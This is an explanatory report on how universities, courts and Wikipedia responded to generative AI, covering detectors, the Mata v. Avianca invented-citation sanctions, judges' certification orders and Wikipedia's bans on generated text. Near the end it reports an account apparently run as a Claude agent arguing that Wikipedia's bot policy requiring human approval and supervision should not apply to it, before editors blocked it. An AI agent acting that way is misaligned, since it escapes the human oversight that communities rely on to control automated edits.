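Teachers still suspect students of using AI after a university switches its detector off, and their suspicions can be wrong too. Davis cites research in which even experts who regularly use AI wrongly flagged at least 4% of human texts. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that doing nothing would be "very counterproductive" if students learned that they could get top marks with AI. Steptoe recommends treating a flag as a lead to follow up with the student, and Turnitin calls its detector "one, but not the only, tool".

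The arithmetic supports this use. In the first row of the table, the detector flags 7,050 papers. Suppose teachers talk to each of those students for 15 minutes, and that 80% of those who generated their essays can't explain them, compared with 10% of the innocent students, who fail because they are nervous. These percentages are invented, but they leave 5,100 guilty students and about 68 innocent ones under suspicion, cutting the share of errors from one in ten to just over 1%. The conversations would take about 1,760 hours, compared with 18,750 hours if teachers discussed all 75,000 papers.

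This works only if the second sign is independent of the first. Another detector is a poor choice because detectors often make the same mistakes. If the seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested had erred independently, all seven would have wrongly flagged about three of the TOEFL essays at most, instead of 18. A teacher's feeling that an essay sounds like ChatGPT isn't fully independent either, since it is based on much the same features of the prose. Drafts, invented references and a conversation about the argument are better evidence.

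*AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), a committee report from Boise State University, advises against adopting detectors or using their output as evidence, though it acknowledges that they may occasionally prompt useful reflection. Washington State's hearings give some support to this advice. Instructors there brought many cases with only a detector score, although a flag was supposed to start an inquiry.

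Even a good detector may not make take-home essays workable. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a professor who used Pangram in 2026 says his student evaluations that spring were his lowest since at least 2019. He thinks students resent the policing but find AI too tempting to resist outside class. He plans to stop requiring well-written responses to the readings and give in-class quizzes instead.

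## May 2023: judges require certificates after lawyers cite invented cases

American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited decision exists. Opposing lawyers have every reason to check. An invented citation is a reference to a case or quotation that a language model made up. Proving that a citation is invented is much easier than proving that an essay was generated, and a judge who suspects that a chatbot helped write a brief can do it without an AI detector. In March 2023 an airline's lawyers found several invented citations in a New York court file.

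### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit in the treaty on international air travel. His lawyers wanted to show that a bankruptcy had paused that limit. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, by the judge, P. Kevin Castel (2023), describes how they tried to do so.

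Steven Schwartz, who had about 30 years' experience, did the research. His firm's database gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, then for supporting cases, then for more. ChatGPT supplied case names, citations and excerpts. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked at any of the cases.

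Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven. Castel could not find several of them either. In April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got an extra week by falsely writing that he was on vacation, then filed excerpts that Schwartz had compiled. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Another cites itself as precedent. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not real.

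Schwartz first admitted on 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. He wrote that he had used the chatbot to "supplement" his research, but at a hearing on 8 June he conceded that he had relied on it for all of it. He also submitted screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and it answered yes. In May he implied that these answers had misled him, though in June he said he had asked only after he became suspicious, and that the answers had confirmed his doubts about the chatbot.

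On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge named as the author of a fake opinion. The court dismissed Mata's suit, Above the Law reported.

Castel had attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his own as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first included the fake opinion's full text and linked its citations. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image of it.

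### What the existing duties covered

Rule 11 requires both lawyers and people who represent themselves to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a federal court paper. The duty continues for as long as the signer defends the paper, and a judge can impose whatever penalty is enough to deter others.

Castel needed no new rule. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not "inherently improper", and that "existing rules impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys".

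Rule 11 required Schwartz to check his cases, but it did not guarantee a penalty for a lawyer who checked them badly and then admitted it. Under the precedents that bound Castel, a judge who considers sanctions on his own initiative can impose them only for bad faith. Castel found bad faith in LoDuca's signing a brief without any inquiry and in the false statements that both men made afterwards. He wrote that poor research alone would have been "merely" unreasonable, and that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April. Avianca could have asked for sanctions for unreasonable conduct, which is easier to prove, but the lawyers would then have had 21 days to withdraw the brief without penalty.

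### Judge Starr's certificate

Brantley Starr, a federal judge in the Northern District of Texas, issued the first American court rule on generative AI on 30 May 2023. The New York Times had reported the *Mata* case three days earlier, and Castel had not yet ruled. Starr's rule was a standing order, which a judge sets for everyone who appears in their court.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces the order in *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*. Every lawyer had to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of the filing or that a human being had checked whatever it drafted "using print reporters or traditional legal databases". Print reporters are bound volumes of court decisions. Lawyers also had to acknowledge that Rule 11 made them responsible for whatever they signed. If a lawyer filed no certificate, Starr would strike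 the lawyer's filings, which removes them from consideration. He later extended the order to people without lawyers and had everyone sign at the start of a case, as a promise about future filings.

The most useful part of Starr's requirement is the instruction on where to check. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, which Starr's wording doesn't count as checking. But Schwartz had also searched for *Varghese* elsewhere and failed to find it, and he kept this from the court. If he had needed to file a certificate, he would have had to drop the citation or sign something false.

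Starr did not ask lawyers to reveal whether they had used AI. He put both alternatives in one sentence, so everyone could sign the same form. Under the original wording, a lawyer who had ChatGPT find the cases but wrote the brief alone could say that AI had drafted none of it. The form in use in 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, closes most of this gap by counting quotations, citations and paraphrases as drafted language.

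Starr required the certificate because chatbots "make stuff up" and because they may be biased. He wrote that lawyers swear an oath to put their prejudices aside, while a program takes no oath and owes no allegiance to a client or the law. Journals had refused to accept AI authors for a similar reason, that a program can't be held accountable. The certificate directly addresses invented material but does little about bias, because an argument can be biased even if every citation is accurate. Starr also wrote that legal briefing was not a suitable use for these tools, but he allowed it for anyone who checked the result.

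Texas lawyers welcomed the order when The Texas Lawbook asked them about it that week. David Coale of Dallas said that Rule 11 already covered what had happened in New York, but he liked having it spelled out and hoped for a national standard in place of "this judge here and that judge there". Another Dallas lawyer, Chad Ruback, had not known before the *Mata* case that ChatGPT invents things, which is a good reason to give lawyers some kind of warning.

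### One brief under five rules

Three more federal judges issued orders within ten days of Starr's, and two Canadian courts followed before the end of June. The table compares Starr's revised order with four of the others.

| Rule, 2023 | Technology covered | What to tell the court | What to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starr, Texas, 30 May | Generative AI used in drafting | Nothing further | That AI will draft nothing, or that a person will check what it drafts |
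| Baylson, Pennsylvania, 6 June | Any AI, used "in any way" | That AI was used | That every citation to the law or the record is accurate |
| Fuentes, Illinois, 8 June | Generative AI used in research or drafting | Which tool, and how | Nothing beyond Rule 11 |
| Vaden, Court of International Trade, 8 June | Generative AI used in drafting | Which program, and which passages | That no confidential business information reached outsiders |
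| Court of King's Bench, Manitoba, 23 June | Artificial intelligence in general | How it was used | Nothing |

A lawyer might write every word of a brief but find the cases through a database that uses AI to interpret search requests. Under Starr's order she would certify that AI drafted nothing, and Vaden's order would not apply to her. Baylson's and Manitoba's wording would require her to disclose the search. Under Fuentes's order she would have to disclose it only if the search feature counts as generative, which she may be unable to find out.

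Vaden's order, unlike the others, was meant to protect commercial secrets that lawyers might type into a chatbot. His court handles trade disputes, in which companies hand over such secrets.

Manitoba's approach differed most from Starr's. Its chief justice, Glenn Joyal, signed a single direction for the whole court, so lawyers there did not have to learn each judge's rule. *Manitoba Court of King’s Bench issues AI directive* (Davidson, 2023) reports that Joyal's direction expressed concern about reliability and accuracy and conceded that nobody could predict how AI would develop. It asked lawyers only to disclose their use of AI, which helps judges decide which briefs to check with more care but does not require lawyers to check them first.

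### The argument over special rules

The fullest case against the orders appeared within months in the legal journal *Judicature*. Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, argued that the orders repeated duties lawyers already had. A lawyer who cites a case without confirming that it exists has already broken Rule 11 and the professional duties of competence and candour to the court, and can lose the right to practise. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and his co-authors doubted that one judge's order would add anything if those penalties did not deter lawyers.

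They also thought the orders did harm. Lawyers would have to learn each judge's definitions, and might have to reveal how they had prepared a case, which they can normally keep private. Many would give up useful tools to be safe. The three preferred one rule for a whole court, adopted after public comment, or a public notice about the risks. They did not object to courts asking people without lawyers whether AI had helped them.

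Judges who had issued orders defended them in Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. Peter Kang, a magistrate judge in California, said that lawyers caught with fake cases kept saying they had not known AI could produce false information, and he saw his order as a way to teach them. That was a reasonable aim, but a notice would achieve it as well as a signed certificate. Gene Pratter, a judge in Pennsylvania, wanted lawyers to put "their own skin in the game".

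A stronger argument for certificates follows from the limit on Castel's power. He noted that his appeals court had mostly found bad faith in false statements of fact, and seldom in bad legal arguments. A lawyer who cites an invented case has made a bad legal argument. If she has also certified that someone looked the case up, and nobody did, she has made a false statement of fact too, and a judge should find it easier to punish her. This works best when she signs a certificate with each filing, as Baylson required. Starr settled on a promise at the start of the case, and a lawyer who later forgets to check has broken that promise but has not made a false statement of fact.

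In February 2024, Law360 counted 23 orders on AI, some with more than one signature, from only about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges. More than a third of the orders dated from May to July 2023, straight after the *Mata* case. Most of the 23 allowed AI if the filer disclosed it and certified that the result was accurate, while a few banned it. One judge in California required the lead trial lawyer to verify generated content personally. Maura Grossman pointed out that in a large case, somebody more junior usually checks the citations.

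### The Fifth Circuit asks for comments

On 21 November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule for all its cases and invited comments, which was the procedure Grossman, Grimm and Brown had recommended. The rule would require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had not used generative AI in drafting, or that "a human" had reviewed all generated text, including citations and legal analysis, for accuracy and approved it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule* reproduced the proposal.

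The Fifth Circuit (2024) published the messages it received from 17 commenters. Some wanted a stricter rule. Gary Sasso, the head of Carlton Fields, a law firm that had forbidden generative AI in its legal work, wrote that the proposal "doesn't go far enough". He argued that a lawyer could have ChatGPT write the whole brief and a first-year colleague look up the cases in it. Nobody would then have searched for the cases that ChatGPT had missed, or worked out how to answer the unfavourable ones. He was right about this gap, and no certificate of accuracy can close it, because an accurate brief can still leave out the decisive case. Alan Goldstein, a Californian lawyer, objected to the words "a human" because they would let anyone do the checking.

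Others thought the rule unnecessary. Brian King of New Orleans wrote that a lazy lawyer could always have copied from an unrelated brief on the internet, and that the existing duties covered this too. The Texas Lawbook carried a warning that the certificate would lead to side disputes over whether lawyers had certified correctly. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in San Antonio, and Grossman proposed a compromise that would delete every mention of AI and have all filers certify that someone had reviewed the citations and legal analysis for accuracy. That wording needs no definition of AI and also covers lawyers who copy from the internet.

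In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit declined to adopt a special rule "at this time". In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers that the rules already required them to check their filings, and added that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense". Starr had said in April that he might "peel my certification back" once lawyers generally understood the problem, Bloomberg Law reported.

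The Fifth Circuit applied its warning in February 2026, when it fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. The court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. Castel had told Schwartz and LoDuca much the same thing.

### What the courts of Texas did next

Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules* counted 28 orders by June 2024. In it, Daniel Linna of Northwestern University predicted that the Fifth Circuit's decision would dissuade other judges from making AI rules. It did not dissuade those in Texas, where the four federal districts have each taken a different approach.

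The Northern District, where Starr sits, adopted Local Civil Rule 7.2(f). Magistrate Judge David Horan sets out its text in *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Horan, 2025). A brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, under a heading of its own, and the judge may ask which parts were prepared that way. A party who files a brief without the heading certifies that no part of it was prepared with generative AI. A lawyer who used it and leaves out the heading has therefore made a false statement to the court, which is more serious than a scientist's failure to include a journal's AI statement. The rule does not mention checking, which it leaves to Rule 11. Horan added no further duties in his own courtroom, but Matthew Kacsmaryk, another judge in the district, still required a certificate like Starr's, according to his website in October 2025.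 Lawyers in his court therefore have to satisfy both requirements, as Grimm had feared.

The Southern District's chief judge reminded filers in May 2025 that they are responsible for whatever they sign, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*. In June 2025, Judge Gonzalez of the Western District began requiring a certificate in all his cases, including civil ones (Gonzalez, 2026). The certificate combines most of what judges in 2023 had asked for separately: disclosure, independent verification, and a statement that no confidential information has leaked.

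The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas has come closest to assessing its own rule. In 2023 it warned litigants that AI tools make mistakes and told them to verify the output. Its *General Order Amending Local Rules* (2025) records that "despite this warning" the court had seen a growing number of filings that nobody had properly checked. From December 2025 the warning expressly applies to everyone, with or without a lawyer, and to everything in a document. The judges also reworded it to try to make it more noticeable.

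Outside Texas, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's rules in May 2026 so that filings must verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". UNC Law Library's account suggests that the court made the change because checking citations burdened court staff. The rule is close to what Rodriguez and Grossman had proposed to the Fifth Circuit. That June, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required certificates only from a firm whose lawyers had already been caught. It suspended the lawyers from practising before it for six months and required the certificates for two years.

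It is hard to say how many such rules now exist because trackers count different things. In mid-2026 the law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, listed 145 entries that require disclosure or verification, 357 that suggest caution and five that prohibit AI. It covers state courts and includes decisions in individual cases, and its categories overlap, so the 145 entries do not mean that orders have increased sixfold since Law360 counted 23 federal ones. The *AI Court Rules Tracker*, run by Elizabeth Guo of Harvard, collects only rules and guidance but includes policies for judges and court staff.

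### Counting the invented citations

The problem of fake cases grew, although Grossman had told Law360 in early 2024 that she expected it to go away as lawyers learned the limits of the technology. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI tool made up. The legal databases attach their own warnings to such decisions.

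| Date | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 | Charlotin's database, worldwide |
| May 2026 | 1,398 | The same |
| June 2026 | 889 and 797 | American decisions with a warning on Lexis and on Westlaw |
| October 2026 | 2,184 | Charlotin's database, worldwide |
| October 2026 | 1,492 | The same, United States only |

About 90% of the 712 decisions were from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Among the American entries, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 4 that involved lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. Not all of these lawyers were punished, since an entry can record only a warning. Where courts imposed a fine or awarded costs, the median was $3,000.

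The problem persists partly because generative tools fail differently from the databases lawyers are used to. Jacob Canter, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, told Law360 that an ordinary database returns nothing when no suitable case exists, whereas a generative tool makes one up. AI tools made for lawyers also produce errors: UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, and Charlotin's database includes filings prepared with AI products from Lexis and Westlaw. Starr's 2023 instruction to check against "traditional legal databases" is less clear now that the same companies sell a chatbot alongside the database, so a lawyer has to open the decision itself to check it.

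People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries. They have the most to gain from a chatbot and the least access to the databases that Starr's order names. Horan's order cites an Oklahoma judge who declined to dismiss a claim permanently, partly for that reason. Free websites can look up a known citation, as Schwartz admitted he knew. Linna would rather have the court check these litigants' citations itself, with the research tools it already has. That would be easier on the litigants, but it would add to the work that judges are complaining about.

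### Judges who use AI

The certificates apply to people who file papers, not to judges. More than 60% of the 112 federal judges who answered a survey had used AI. These judges are a small share of the federal bench, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, so the true proportion could be lower. Having used AI also doesn't mean that a judge has let it draft a ruling.

Still, invented citations have reached rulings. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order and sent the case back, and Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In India the Supreme Court asked for a sworn list of the disputed citations in an insolvency tribunal's order, though the use of AI there was only alleged. The other side or the judge can catch an invented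 case in a brief before it does any damage, but a ruling that relies on one takes effect at once, and the losing party has to appeal to overturn it.

### Whether certificates reduced invented citations

No published study appears to have measured whether the certificates worked. The rise in recorded cases does not show that they failed, because most American judges never required one and far more people were using AI by 2026. There were also too few early cases to show that certificates worked. Vaquill's figures give 18 American cases involving lawyers in 2023 and 2024 combined. If 2% of judges had orders, about 0.4 of those cases would be expected to come before them even if the orders had no effect.

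Recorded cases are also a poor measure because they depend on how hard the court looks. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a judge receives 20 briefs a year with an invented citation, and the clerks notice five of them. A certificate then halves the number of bad briefs to ten, but the court is now alert to the problem and the clerks catch nine. The recorded total rises from five to nine even though the certificate worked. Judges who write standing orders about AI are presumably the ones who look hardest.

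A proper test would have to find invented citations without relying on judges to notice them. Researchers could draw a random sample of briefs, including some from before ChatGPT, and look up every citation. Software can now do much of this, and Charlotin has built a citation checker. Researchers could also compare judges within the same federal district, since many districts assign cases at random. If one judge requires a certificate and another does not, their cases should otherwise be similar, so a difference in the rate of invented citations would probably be due to the certificate. This comparison might underestimate the certificate's effect, because a lawyer who learns to check citations for one judge is likely to check them for the other too.

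## December 2022 to March 2026: Wikipedia moves from failed proposals to a ban on generated article text

English Wikipedia's volunteer editors make the rules for articles through open discussion, so nobody there can make a rule just by signing it, the way Judge Starr made his rule on AI. The editors took more than three years after ChatGPT's release to ban generated article text, while Stack Overflow's moderators took five days to ban generated answers.

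### How editors make a rule

Wikipedia's pages of advice and rules have three main ranks. Any editor can write an essay, which binds nobody. Editors should generally follow guidelines, though exceptions may apply. Policies are stronger, and all editors should normally follow them.

To turn a draft into a guideline or policy, an editor opens a request for comment, a public discussion that any editor can join. It usually stays open for weeks. Then someone who took no part in it closes it by judging whether the participants reached consensus. The closer considers how many people took each side, how good their arguments were and whether the arguments fit existing policy, so a majority may not be enough.

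The procedure can be awkward even for experienced closers. On 4 November 2022, less than four weeks before ChatGPT's release, three editors closed a request for comment about people who create articles in bulk. This was an old problem. In 2002 a program had turned American census data into thousands of short articles about towns. A proposal for a noticeboard to discuss such articles failed. On another question, participants had ranked seven options. RoySmith, Katie and TheSandDoctor (2022) wrote in *Closing statement for Article Creation at Scale RFC* that it was unclear how to score the rankings, "so we needed to improvise".

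If Wikipedia's editors reach no consensus, the existing rules stay in place, even when most editors want a new one. Suppose 100 editors discuss generated text. Thirty want a total ban, 40 want a ban that exempts grammar correction, and 30 want no new rule. Seventy want some kind of ban, but a total ban may get only 30 supporters, and the milder version only 40 if the strictest editors refuse to compromise.

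People who want to change a Wikipedia rule also have to supply evidence for the change, and in December 2022 nobody had much evidence about ChatGPT. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026), published in Wikipedia's own newspaper, The Signpost, reports a later example. In summer 2026, 74 people made 163 comments on when new accounts should gain extra editing rights. They changed only when the count starts, and the editor who closed the discussion noted a general lack of evidence for changing anything else.

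### The rules that already applied

In the meantime, editors relied on rules about content. The verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check an article's claims in published sources. Another policy forbids original research, meaning facts or conclusions that no published source supports. A guideline on reliable sources helps editors decide which publications to trust.

These rules apply to any text, whether a person or a machine wrote it. An editor who found an invented reference could remove the claim without proving that a chatbot had produced it, which is an advantage over the universities' misconduct rules. But somebody had to open the sources first, and checking an article with 30 cited sentences would take two and a half hours at five minutes each.

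### The drafts that failed

On 6 December 2022 Richard Knipel, a longtime editor, used ChatGPT to write the first draft of an article called "Artwork title". Another editor asked ChatGPT about "weaponized incompetence" and got a decent overview with fabricated citations. From 2023 editors worked on a proposed policy on large language models. At times the draft advised people unfamiliar with the tools to avoid them, and it warned of libel and copyright infringement.

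Proposals for a general rule failed in 2023 and 2024. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) describes a deadlock between editors who wanted to limit or ban bulk generated text and editors who wanted to enforce the existing rules "whether AI or not". The second group had a reasonable case, because editors could already remove text that was inaccurate, biased or poorly sourced, and it is hard to say what harm other generated text does. Others thought a ban would be too harsh, because the tools helped them work faster, or unenforceable, because nobody could prove who had used one. Editors also commonly objected to the proposals' vague wording.

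Minor uses of AI caused much of the difficulty in wording a rule. According to Bjork-James, editors who favoured AI kept raising the possibility of a ban on grammar checks, which he considers a straw man, while their opponents struggled to agree on even a minimum list of forbidden uses. The worry had some basis, since ICML's ban of January 2023, read literally, covered using AI to correct grammar.

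The draft never became a policy. Editors kept it as an essay, and by June 2026 they had relabelled it as Wikipedia's information page on large language models. The page warns of invented statements and references but isn't binding.

In 2023, without a new rule, some editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, which finds bad generated text and repairs or removes it, including whole articles on things that don't exist. It had more than 200 registered volunteers by early 2026. Its guide to the signs of AI writing includes promotional words such as "breathtaking", overuse of "moreover", and curly quotation marks where Wikipedia uses straight ones. People produce all of these too, so they are better reasons to check a text than to delete it.

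### Narrow rules pass first

By August 2025 editors had agreed on limits on generated images and on generated comments in discussions. Under the rule on comments, editors may strike out or hide a comment that is "obviously generated (not merely refined)" by a language model. They may also close a formal discussion early if generated comments have made it irrelevant or disruptive.

These rules were probably easier to pass because few editors had a reason to defend using chatbots in discussions. A discussion is meant to show what editors think, and a chatbot's opinion doesn't help with that. The word "refined" also protected people who had only used a chatbot to correct their English.

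Meanwhile, editors were also resisting generated text from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers. In June 2025 the foundation began testing AI summaries at the top of articles. One editor called this a "ghastly idea", and the foundation halted the test the same month.

Editors next dealt with AI-generated articles. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains that deleting an article normally requires consensus in a seven-day discussion, with a faster procedure for clear cases such as vandalism. One volunteer who reviews new articles complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". Discussing an article for a week takes far more work than generating one. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quoted the argument that generating bogus content quickly is "problematic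 if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

Since August 2025 an administrator has been able to delete a generated page without discussion if it shows a sign that "any reasonable human review" would have removed. There were three such signs:

- text that the chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your article about";
- references to implausible works that do not exist;
- nonsensical citations.

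This is close to the standard arXiv adopted in May 2026 for suspending authors. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded the clean-up project and edits as Chaotic Enby, called the deletion rule a "band-aid" because many generated articles showed none of the signs and still needed a week's discussion.

### How much generated text there was, and what was wrong with it

Researchers at Princeton University made the best-known estimate in October 2024. They calibrated detectors to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, then ran them on about 3,000 English articles created that August. The detectors flagged about 5%, or 150 articles. Roughly 30 of those would be false alarms at a 1% error rate, which leaves about 120, or 4%. The true share was probably higher, because the detectors also miss some generated text. Some flagged articles promoted businesses or political interests, while others were on harmless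 topics and their writers had perhaps only used AI for help with the writing.

The newer figures come from Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains students and others to edit and brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, staff ran all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through the AI-text detector Pangram, which flagged 178, or 5.8%. None of the flagged articles dated from before ChatGPT's release, and the share flagged rose every term after it, so the average understates the recent rate. The participants were supervised newcomers, so the figure may not apply to other people who create articles.

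About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month of summer 2025 checking the 178 articles by hand. They expected invented sources, but only 7% of the articles had any. In more than two-thirds, plausible sentences cited real and relevant sources that did not contain the information, which is harder to notice. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

That finding shows a large gap in the speedy deletion rule. Of 178 articles, about 12 had a fake source that might have justified deletion on sight, while at least 120 or so had citations that would look fine until somebody read the source. The sentences might have been true, but a reader could not have confirmed them from the sources cited.

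Wiki Education did not report the same check on articles that Pangram had not flagged, so it is unclear how much worse the generated ones were. Students also misread sources when they write without a chatbot, but a careless student would rarely get nearly every citation in an article wrong.

From autumn 2025 the organisation checked its participants' edits with Pangram in near real time, sent automatic warnings and reverted generated text. Based on the trend, it had expected about 25% of participants to add generated text to live articles, but only 5% did. However, the 25% is a projection, and there was no group of unmonitored students to compare with. Pangram had also donated its service. The detector made mistakes on bibliographies and outlines, so staff stopped sending warnings for those exercises.

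Chatbots did better at tasks other than writing. Students in seven of the autumn classes gave 102 survey responses about using AI to find gaps in articles, locate sources or correct grammar, and 87% of the responses called it helpful. Bjork-James mentions a test by the editor Tilman Bayer, who asked GPT-5 Thinking to look for errors in every article featured on the main page over one month. It flagged 56 possible errors, and Bayer confirmed 38.

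### From two sentences to a general ban

On 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025), editors promoted a two-sentence text to a guideline, the first version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models. It stated that the models can be useful tools but are "not good at creating entirely new Wikipedia articles", so editors should not use them to generate new articles "from scratch".

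This rule did not stop an editor from pasting ten generated paragraphs into an existing article, and someone who gave a chatbot a page of notes could argue that the result wasn't written from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors saw the rule's wording as a placeholder. A longer replacement failed to pass, but the editor who closed the discussion recorded a "consensus for better guidelines" in the same spirit.

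Lebleu then proposed another text, written with the help of the clean-up project, and editors adopted it on 20 March 2026. Wikipedia's revised guideline on writing articles with large language models forbids editors to use a model "to generate or rewrite article content", in new or existing articles, because the results often violate the site's core content policies. It makes two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, if the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they follow separate guidance.

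Reports put the count at either 40 to 2 or 44 to 2. The better-supported figure is 40 to 2, which appears in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, a report based partly on an email from Lebleu. Adair's "more than 40 editors" would fit either. The count did not formally decide the matter, since the closer had to judge consensus, but that was easy with only two people opposed.

### Why this text passed

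Lebleu told 404 Media that "the mood was shifting". Administrators were getting more and more reports about language models, and editors "were being overwhelmed". This helps explain why a general ban could pass in 2026 but not in 2023. It explains less well why one text failed and another passed within about four months, because reviewers had already been complaining of a flood since the previous summer.

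The wording probably made the difference. The March text is short, and it settles the dispute over grammar checks by naming what is allowed. It also addresses part of the objection about enforcement by warning that some people write like a language model. Editors therefore need more than signs of style to justify sanctions and should check whether the text complies with the content policies. An editor who thought those policies were sufficient could accept this more easily than a rule that relied on guessing who had written a sentence. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, praised the guideline to Adair for being simple and clear.

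That month, an account called TomWikiAssist, which identified itself as run by Anthropic's model Claude, also created an article. It argued that Wikipedia's bot policy, which requires human approval and supervision, should not apply to it because an AI agent is more than a bot. Editors blocked the account. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down*, reported that this was the first block of a self-proclaimed AI agent. The editors thought a person had probably set up the account and was still in control. Lebleu worried about scale, because an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

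The near-unanimity may also partly reflect who took part. Forty-two people is a small group to decide a rule that covers every article in the encyclopedia. When a discussion with 89 participants reached consensus that summer to add a feature to the main page, Czarking0 and colleagues called it a "relatively local consensus" given how many people see that page. Editors who quietly use chatbots had little reason to join the March discussion and defend the practice. Some participants in the wider debate wanted to go further, and the veteran editor David Lovett told Adair that he didn't think the rule was strict enough.

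Press coverage of the ban was mostly favourable, according to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026). One opinion piece suggested that Wikipedia might have solved the problem of AI "slop" for everyone.

### German Wikipedia's stricter ban

German Wikipedia had acted five weeks earlier by a different procedure, a formal vote of its editors. The vote ended on 15 February 2026 with 208 in favour (65.8%) and 108 against, as The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reported. Several opponents argued that such a far-reaching decision should need a two-thirds majority, which the ban missed by three votes.

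| Use of a language model | English Wikipedia, March 2026 | German Wikipedia, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a passage for an article | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Rewording one's own sentence | Allowed after review, if the model adds no content | Forbidden beyond spelling and grammar |
| Translating from another edition | Allowed under separate guidance | Allowed after a full check for accuracy |
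| Writing a comment in a discussion | Others may strike or hide it if it is obviously generated | Forbidden |
| Sanctions | Need more evidence than style | Permanent block possible for repeat offenders, on very clear evidence |

The two rules differ most in practice for editors who write clumsily. On English Wikipedia they can use a chatbot's smoother version of a sentence after checking that it still matches the source, while on German Wikipedia they can accept only corrections to spelling and grammar. English Wikipedia allows this despite some risk, and its rule includes a warning that a model may change a sentence's meaning so that the cited source no longer supports it. The German rule is hard to enforce because nobody can see whether an editor or a chatbot thought of a better verb. One German voter called the ban "well-intentioned" but unenforceable without methods of detection. Even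 some supporters thought it excessive to include discussion pages.

Until March 2026, English Wikipedia had been the more lenient edition, with a clean-up project and a rule for deleting the worst pages. Russian Wikipedia's editors were discussing generative models by the first week of February 2023, when one warned that they might cause more trouble than automatic translation had. More than two years later, *Using AI on the Russian Wikipedia* (VladimirPF, 2025) described a community still discussing the opportunities as well as the problems. The most lenient rule is that of Wikimedia Commons, a sister site that stores images and other files for all the editions. It accepts generated files that have a clear educational purpose and respect copyright, so it can host generated pictures that the encyclopedias mostly refuse to show.

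### Enforcement since March 2026

The March guideline restricted what editors could add but did little about generated text already in articles. To help remove that text, editors adopted Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content later in 2026. If a discussion establishes that someone has a history of adding generated text, other editors may undo a series of that person's edits without reviewing each one. They can also propose deleting articles that the person wrote essentially alone, and an administrator may delete them if nobody objects within five days.

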